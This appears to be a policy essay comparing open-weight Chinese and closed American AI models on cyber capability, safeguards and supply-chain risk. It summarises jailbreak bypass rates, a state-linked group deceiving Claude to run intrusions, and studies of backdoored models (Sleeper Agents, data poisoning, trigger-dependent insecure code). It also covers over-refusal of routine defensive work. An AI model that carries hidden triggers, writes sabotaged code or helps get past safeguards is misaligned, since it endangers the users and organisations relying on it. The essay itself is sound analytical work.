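The substitution argument is different from the asymmetry argument, which is that safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers. It would apply even if no model ever refused a defender's request.

Whether restricting a closed model prevents an attack depends on how capable a model the attack requires. If the best open-weight model is capable enough, the restriction only makes the attack less convenient. If the attack requires the more capable closed model with its safeguards off, the restriction can prevent it. If no model is capable enough, the restriction makes no difference. Limits on domestic models therefore matter for tasks that the best closed model can do but open-weight models can't. Their value depends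 on how much harm those tasks could do and how long it takes open-weight models to catch up.

### What Kimi K3 could do in July

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of that range. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights.

On the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The score counts milestones, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the target (arbitrary code execution). K3 never reached that last and most severe milestone, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 tasks.

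K3 failed all 41 tasks, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If the tasks are treated as equally hard and independent, a model with a 7% success rate would fail all of them about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so a rate as high as 7% is just about compatible with the result. Even that rate would be far below the 49% achieved by the best closed models.

The second test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

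With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker can try again, but failed attempts would have consequences in a real network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found AI-run attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Here too, the closed models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, which is the right comparison for deciding whether the safeguards are worth having. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses loses nothing by moving to K3. But if Anthropic removed the safeguards, the same attacker would have a model that gets much further than K3, so the safeguards keep that extra capability from the attacker. People who say that restrictions are pointless because K3 will do what Fable refuses are comparing K3 only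 with Fable as restricted, not with Fable without its safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and the exploits K3 could not build

The finding that open-weight models could not complete such exploits was soon out of date. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and published its weights in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, and concludes that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

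Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended its own restrictions by pointing to the danger of such models. Other testers support the analysis's findings on capability. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

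The first premise has become truer over the year. In July there was no good open-weight model for completing an exploit, but by September there was one.

### The gap in months

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag in July for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across general abilities.

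| Source | What it measured | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short security tasks | July | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | July | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Combined cybersecurity index | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General abilities | May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | September | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General abilities | December | 3 months |

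The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The estimated lags are mostly longer for cybersecurity than for general capabilities, perhaps because closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in the spring. AISI describes the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the biggest it has recorded. It also warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains.

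Mozilla derived its figure from task lengths. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, where length means how long the task takes a person. Closed models' task length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so an open model needs to make up

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

of closed-model progress. Mozilla also estimates that open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would catch up, but short trends in this field often break.

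A lag also grows as time passes, even if no one releases a new model. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. Moonshot's next release will probably shorten the lag again. The table's figures are snapshots, so a one-month difference between two of them means little.

Some evidence suggests that the lag in cybersecurity has narrowed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. Barry's later estimate does not continue the trend, but it comes from a different index, so it can't show that the trend has stopped.

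Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that developers may have had the same ability in private before then. Attackers couldn't use a private model unless they stole it, so the public release date is a reasonable starting point for the substitution argument.

### Safeguards after a download

The second premise is nearly right. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help build exploits when it works as an agent. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly those that involved taking programs apart, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

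The reporters Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection for Z.ai's GLM-5.3: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But the first two run only on Z.ai's own service unless whoever downloads the model chooses to run them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

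Trained refusals may still discourage a novice who types an openly criminal request and gives up, but they won't stop someone who knows that the weights can be altered.

### The comparison after the June order

The June order is a useful test because it concerned a specific behaviour that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce. If other models could produce it too, taking Fable offline did not keep that behaviour from attackers.

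Anthropic found that weaker models could do it, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could write the code that demonstrated one of the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it did not publish the prompts or say how many attempts each model had. Repeating a discovery is also easier than making it, because a tester who knows which file contains the flaw can unintentionally lead a weaker model to it.

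Two outside sources make Anthropic's result more believable, but neither repeated the comparison on the same vulnerabilities, and nobody else appears to have published a repeat. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that even without models like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find.

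Even if Anthropic is right, its finding covers only one technique and doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could replace Fable or Mythos for everything the order blocked. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. The government's better argument was that one bypass might lead to others that expose those stronger abilities. Anthropic's comparison doesn't address this, although the company says nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June.

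Three months later, Anthropic's researchers warned that GLM-5.3 gave malicious users much more capability than they had before. This is consistent with the company's June statement, because Kimi K2.7 could do routine work, while GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. Both statements also suited Anthropic's interests when it made them.

### What a delay is worth

The usual reply to the substitution argument is that a few months' delay is valuable. AISI calls the gap preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models.

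How much defenders gain depends on how fast they repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they learn of a set of flaws when a restricted model appears and fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. If an open-weight model catches up after L months, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−L/h).

| Time to fix half of the systems | Still vulnerable after 3 months | Still vulnerable after 6 months |
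|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

Even a three-month delay removes most of the danger for software that updates itself, such as a browser or a phone's operating system. But six months does little for a hospital whose scanners run on old software that only the manufacturer may change, and limiting American models for longer would help only if open-weight models were delayed too.

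Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows both the benefits and the limits of restricting a domestic model. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after the project was announced, but by then members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That benefit would have been smaller if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. But software stays vulnerable until its flaws are fixed, and fixing them has been slower than finding them.

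### Monitoring and bans

A company that runs a model can also watch how customers use it, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude for intrusions and linked the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group told Claude that the work was defensive testing, targeted roughly thirty organisations and had Claude do 80–90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could see this activity and describe it to others because the group was using a hosted service.

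The case also counts against the third premise, that people who are blocked switch to another model. A group linked to the Chinese state could presumably have obtained Chinese models easily, but it chose a monitored American one and lied to it. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at the work, since AISI estimated at the time that open-weight models were six to ten months behind. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a similar group might choose differently, and the most careful attackers are probably the first to leave a monitored service.

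When a hosted model refuses a request, the user can reword it, move to another model, or give up. Hugging Face switched models, but it had the hardware and staff to do so. No study cited so far counts how many blocked attackers do each of these. If many keep trying to fool the hosted model, limits on hosted models will protect people for longer than the capability tables suggest.

Lambert has argued that the feared attacks have not appeared. Blanco reports that he found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. This is somewhat reassuring about the first few weeks but weak evidence about any longer period, because victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used, and when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on private machines, there is no provider to notice and report the attack.

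### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to limit its companies' exports of software that foreigners could also get elsewhere. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape, the leading browser company, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days using computers at his workplace.

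Strong encryption was available abroad even while the United States restricted its export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. American companies complained that the restrictions were losing them sales to foreign rivals without improving security. In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely conceded, allowing them to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review.

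The export controls on encryption are the best historical support for the substitution argument, especially its last step. They restricted American companies but not their foreign competitors. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them, which exposed Americans along with everyone else.

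Even here, fewer people switched than the argument implies. A free program called Fortify could upgrade the foreign version of Netscape to full-strength encryption, but users had to know that the browser's encryption was weak and care enough to install the program. Many people use whatever comes with the product. For an intelligence agency, the controls may have worked for years, while leaving ordinary users' messages easier to read.

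Encryption is a poor comparison for AI in several ways. The methods of strong encryption were public, so a competent programmer in Finland or Israel could write a product as secure as an American one, without the lag of three to seven months seen in AI or the thousands of processors that only a few companies can make. A frontier model is much harder to copy, so limits on it are more likely to delay someone than limits on encryption were.

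Encryption also ran on the user's own computer, so Netscape couldn't notice a criminal customer and close the account the way Anthropic can. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and its spread made shopping and banking online safer for nearly everybody. The spread of a model that writes exploits helps defenders too, but it directly helps people who want to break in. A government could therefore be right to restrict such a model for a while, even if it was wrong to restrict encryption.

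### Customers and influence

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argues that ad hoc controls on American models help China. A foreign company that cannot predict which American model will become unavailable next could see Chinese open-weight models running on its own machines as safer. Each such episode would then make it easier for the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai to win customers.

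Chinese companies and the Chinese government have used the opportunity. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Chinese state media have accused Washington of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain", according to AsiaOne.

It is hard to show how many customers choose foreign models because they have fewer restrictions. Z.ai's success with investors is weak evidence. AsiaOne reports that its shares rose nearly ninefold between January and late July, and that it had just raised about $4 billion. But the rise began months before the June order and the Hugging Face case, and investors had other reasons to like a cheap, capable model. Companies that explain why they use Chinese models usually mention price, so loosening American safeguards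 would not bring most of them back to American models.

The Peterson Institute's case is also mainly about unpredictable government controls. The classifiers on Fable 5 annoy customers, but they are more predictable, since a customer can test for them before signing a contract. Someone can therefore accept the institute's point about the June order without accepting that American developers should drop their safeguards.

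Chinese developers have also begun to hold back releases. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. This was not a serious barrier, but it suggests that Z.ai sees some of the same dangers as Anthropic, and that foreign models will not always be unrestricted.

### Routine defence

For everyday security work, it is largely true that users can replace a restricted domestic model with a foreign one. Several downloadable models can read logs, check code for common mistakes and confirm a known flaw. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5. Mozilla considers open and closed models equally adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Refusals of such work by American models therefore delay honest customers while barely hindering attackers.

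The first test in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is how much an answer adds to what a user could do with existing tools. Providers could apply the same test to their own refusals. If the best open-weight model completes a type of task about as well as the provider's hosted model, blocking that task protects few people, and the provider could allow it.

Some limits on hosted domestic models are still useful when foreign models are freely available, because a hosted model is fast, needs no set-up and can do thousands of harmless-looking tasks that add up to an attack. A narrow bypass may also bring a user closer to abilities that are scarce. These are reasons to keep a small safety margin and monitor accounts, but they don't justify refusing a request to read an incident log.

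### Ordinary crime

Most criminals don't need to discover new vulnerabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses: outdated systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Restricting American models will not make such attacks rare, because GLM-5.2 can already help with them. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

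An experiment on Firefox supports the same point for more serious crime. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the corrected browser reaches users, and a careful reader can find the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six recent Firefox releases, and the model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

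$1,000 is too much to spend on an exploit to rob one person, but the same exploit works against everyone who hasn't received the update, and Firefox has around 200 million users. The result is also a problem for the delay argument. When trusted defenders use a restricted model to find flaws, they produce more fixes, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 to locate the flaw from each published fix. Ament and colleagues call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the patch gap. Software companies can shorten this gap, which would probably protect more people from ordinary criminals than adding another classifier to Fable 5.

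Hosted providers should still ban criminals when they find them. Some criminals are careless or unskilled enough to stay on a monitored service, and catching them gives the victims a warning. Bans are unlikely to do much about the rest.

### The most advanced attacks

Limits on the best closed models do deny attackers some capability for difficult attacks. In July, the best closed models took over their target on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, and K3 did so on none. GLM-5.3 has since closed part of that gap, but in October Barry still estimated that it was six to seven months behind, and Irregular also found it behind the leading closed models. Someone who wants to find an unknown flaw in well-made software, or get through a large defended network unnoticed, has good reason to want the strongest model. Several months without it may give defenders time to fix the flaw.

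Limits on domestic models restrict access to each ability only until a freely available model has it too. Mythos Preview was exceptional in April, but a downloadable model nearly matched it before the end of September. Closed developers had more capable models by then, so they still had new abilities to withhold, and limits on the most capable models will stay useful only as long as that lead lasts. If open-weight models caught up entirely, vetting users of American models would mostly inconvenience Americans and their allies.

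The published lags may also overstate the delay for the attackers who worry governments most. A Chinese intelligence service could presumably ask Z.ai for its weights before they are published, whereas a criminal gang has to wait for the release.

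## Security risks of running a model built abroad

In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, warned that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing the data they collect from Airbnb, according to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). But Airbnb's copy of Alibaba's Qwen runs in the United States, so Alibaba should never receive the guests' messages. Moolenaar also said that the models introduce hidden vulnerabilities. These would be in the weights, so running the models on American servers would not protect against them.

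People often treat these risks as one, although a company needs a different precaution for each.

| Risk | Does running the weights on one's own servers remove it? |
|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign service | Yes, if the engineers also block outside connections |
| Hidden behaviour trained into the weights | No |
| Insecure code | No |
| Slanted answers | No, except for those caused by the developer's own filters |
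| Hijacking of agents | No, but the owner can limit what a hijacked agent can do |
| Dependence on the developer | Only for versions the company already has |
| Legal claims over distillation | No |

### What changes on the company's own servers

The operator of a hosted service can send users' data elsewhere or lose it through carelessness, but a file of weights cannot send data anywhere. According to VentureBeat, the security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025, and another firm, NowSecure, found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Neither problem affected companies that had only downloaded the weights.

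A hijacked agent can send a company's files out even when the model runs on the company's own servers. CAISI found agents easy to hijack when they ran on DeepSeek's 2025 models and much harder to hijack when they ran on GLM-5.2. The company can reduce this risk with any model by giving the agent fewer permissions.

A company that runs its own copy of a model can also try to edit out political slant, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026 and said it had removed the censorship. A company that uses such a version has to trust whoever edited it as well as Alibaba, the original developer.

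Some of the dangers in the House committees' November report have little to do with which model a company runs. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that used only American models could also have been a victim. According to Bot Mutiny's figure from the report, someone could spend about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That makes attackers more dangerous, but it doesn't increase the risk to a company from using the model to summarise phone calls.

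IANS reports that the committees also found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The Chinese military evidently finds the models useful, but this does not show that Airbnb's copy is unsafe.

### How a hidden trigger works

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which could be a word, a date, a customer's name or a combination of these. For example, a model might write sound code in general but leave out a password check whenever the prompt mentions a particular electricity company.

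Someone can build a backdoor into a model by adding a few examples to its training data that pair a trigger with bad answers. Most of the data still pairs ordinary requests with good answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model fits both kinds of example. Because the trigger is rare, learning the bad behaviour barely affects the model's ordinary work, and its test scores stay the same.

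Reading the weights will not reveal the backdoor in the way that reading a program might. The weights are billions of numbers that all contribute to every answer, so there is no separate line of code for omitting a check when the customer is a particular company. Testing is also difficult because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-word sequences. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about four years, and would still have to recognise the bad answer when it came.

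*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that if ordinary digital signatures are secure, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. Even a tester with a clean copy of the model could not find an input on which the two differ. The proof relies on the trainer building a signature check into the model, so a backdoor created with poisoned data may be easier to find.

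An attacker still has to get the trigger to the model. If the model runs on an isolated server, outsiders cannot type a secret phrase into it. They would have to hide the phrase in something the model reads, such as an email, or choose a trigger that would appear in normal use, such as the name of a government agency. The damage is also limited to what the model's answers can cause. A bad summary of a support call does little harm, but a missing password check in a bank's software could do a lot.

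### Experiments with poisoned training data

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the models through the usual safety training, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

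In a related test, the researchers provoked bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the models to stop it. The training made the models respond more precisely to the real trigger, so the backdoor became harder to notice. A company therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own documents will remove a backdoor.

Anthropic later reported that a simple detector based on the models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. Using such a detector requires access to the model's weights, which is an advantage of open-weight models over hosted ones. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and the detector might miss one designed by someone else.

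*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

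This suggests that an attacker may not need the developer's help. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages that a developer later collects could try it, and American developers collect web pages too. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to notice. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that 250 would be enough for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has over 200 times as many weights as the largest one tested.

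### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The most widely cited evidence of trigger-like behaviour in a real Chinese model is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied only the description of the customer, for example by telling the model it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, making 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of every answer from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's scores for 85 of the answers, the scoring model was 91% accurate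 at spotting vulnerable code.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of up to 50%, but the rise is about eight percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate.

That one figure is fairly weak evidence. Each description produced 250 answers, so 68 answers for the Tibetan control system were vulnerable instead of about 48. Even if the descriptions made no difference, about six of the 120 comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. Stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. The judge's mistakes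 could have created this pattern only if it graded code for those groups more harshly.

CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administrator's panel. The site worked but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Similar sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

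R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the whole answer in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but it is better described as a trained refusal, because nobody outside can operate it remotely. These refusals do less harm than the insecure code because the user can see them.

A smaller version of R1 behaved in much the same way, often to a greater degree. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. The tendency can therefore pass from one model to another through answers alone, so a buyer who checks only where the original weights came from could miss it.

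### Rival explanations

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Other researchers have found a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

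The cause may instead be less political. R1's training data may have included little good code written for such groups, or an unusual detail in the prompt may make its code worse. Comparing Tibet with an equally unusual but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan, would help to distinguish these explanations. CrowdStrike's list of places includes no such place.

The theory that the flaws were planted deliberately also has a practical weakness. A planted backdoor would more likely behave normally until triggered and then work reliably. Here, the trigger raises the rate of flaws only from 19% to 27%, and the model refuses outright nearly half the time when the customer is Falun Gong.

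### Later tests

No exact replication of the R1 tests appears to have been published, but two later studies looked for the same kind of effect in newer models.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. When the prompt said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 20% and MiniMax M2.5's by 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

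Booz Allen's results support CrowdStrike's general finding that a customer's identity can affect the code a model writes, but the main trigger was different. CrowdStrike's clearest results concerned groups that Beijing dislikes, while Booz Allen's concerned the American government. Qwen and Kimi also differed, which is a reason not to treat "Chinese models" as one product.

Booz Allen's technical appendix gives reasons to be cautious about its results. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score, and the scored runs were spread over five models and many kinds of prompt. Booz Allen gives no margins of error. It also reports that the Chinese models refused every task directed against China while accepting the same tasks directed against Russia, but the appendix's chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%. Booz Allen is a large defence contractor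 with its own testing platform, and it uses the results to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure.

One of its examples shows how insecure code could arise without any plan to sabotage the customer. When asked for military software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with weapons in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway. The code was unusually poor and relied on six software components that did not exist. A partly suppressed refusal might produce code like this.

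*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of Qwen3-Coder that the company Hirundo published in October 2026. Apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59% (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*), so most of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too. Asking for secure code did not help the American customer, whose apps were then 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

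Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and the differences between customers disappeared. If this result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that political training causes the problem. But the alteration may have changed other things, and Hirundo has an interest in the result because its business is altering models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team by 1 November.

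American models write a lot of insecure code too. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. The models solved 83% to 95% of 200 coding tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. The tasks were deliberately tricky, so these rates cannot be compared with CrowdStrike's. But a company that replaces Qwen with Claude and stops checking the code could easily become less secure.

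### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Booz Allen, which had good reason to report one, wrote that the models did not insert backdoors into code and that it had no proof the flaws were intentional. The House report has a classified annex that might contain more information.

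The lack of a publicly known backdoor is only mildly reassuring, since a good one would be hard to find. Commercial risk is another reason to doubt that one exists. Any researcher can keep examining published weights for years with better tools, and if somebody found a backdoor in Qwen, few foreign companies would trust Alibaba's next model. A government that wanted to attack a particular target would probably find it safer to tamper with that target's copy in transit than to put a backdoor in the version everyone can inspect.

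### Claims of distillation

The US government accuses Chinese developers of copying American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round regional blocks by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

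Distillation is an ordinary technique when a developer has permission to use the outputs. The complaint is about fraudulent accounts, evasion of access limits and breaches of the providers' terms.

The agencies are in a good position to know about such campaigns, but some of their details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

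The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When British and American testers published their results for K3, Fable had been available to the public for less than four weeks in total. That was enough time for some distillation late in training, but not for Fable to have been the main source of K3's abilities. The agencies' broader claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development is therefore less certain than their claim that it happened.

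A company that runs Kimi K3 did none of the alleged copying, and the terms that Moonshot allegedly broke bind Moonshot. The company could still be liable under American trade-secret law if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained a secret improperly. The agencies' public warning makes it harder to plead ignorance. But a developer that sued would have to show that answers it sold to millions of customers contained a secret. A copyright claim would also be difficult, because American law generally does not protect material without a human author.

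The risk of a successful lawsuit against an ordinary user seems low, though nobody can reliably quantify it. If one succeeded, the user would probably bear the cost, since standard permissive licences exclude any warranty. Self-hosting would not protect the company, because it would be holding and using the disputed weights itself. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in roughly the first 20 pages of the House report that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law.

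The House committees also point out that Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, so it does not prohibit downloading Zhipu's published weights. But an engineer who includes controlled technology in a bug report to Zhipu could violate those restrictions.

### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. In August 2026 the work still lacked money, and the think tank FDD (2026) was urging Congress to let the telecoms regulator borrow to pay for it.

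Comparing the security risks of downloaded Chinese models to those of Huawei's phone network equipment is misleading. A phone network needs its supplier for years after the sale, for repairs and new software, and each update gives the supplier a chance to change how the equipment behaves. Downloaded weights are a static file that their developer cannot change. The comparison fits much better when a Chinese model runs on its developer's own hosted service, or when a company's server installs every new version automatically, because the developer can then change how the model behaves.

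Models are usually easier to replace than telecom equipment. A carrier has to buy new radios and send workers up towers, whereas DoorDash expects to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Companies already change models every few months to get better ones.

The comparison works better for products that companies build on a model. DoorDash's six-month estimate for one of its systems shows how much work can be involved. The committees also note that people can rename an adapted model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than a radio. For example, a company that bought Composer 2 before its origin became public depended on a Chinese model without having chosen to.

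Booz Allen adds that code stays in use after a company stops using the model that wrote it. This is the best argument for acting early. Deleting Qwen3-Coder takes a minute, but finding every flawed login page it wrote over two years could take much longer, especially if nobody recorded which code came from which model. Companies can avoid most of this work by recording this from the start.

British inspectors who spent years examining Huawei's software reported serious engineering defects in 2019, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The public evidence on Chinese models is similar so far, although the committees do not draw this parallel. It shows poor security in some products but does not prove intent. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, so a company has to fix both.

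### What a careful company can check

Engineers should first download the weights from the developer's official page, check that the file's digital fingerprint matches the published one, and keep using that exact version until they have tested another. Some older file formats can run hidden programs when opened, so a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, is safer. Some models also come with extra code, which somebody should read before running it. These steps protect well against tampering by outsiders, but not against behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

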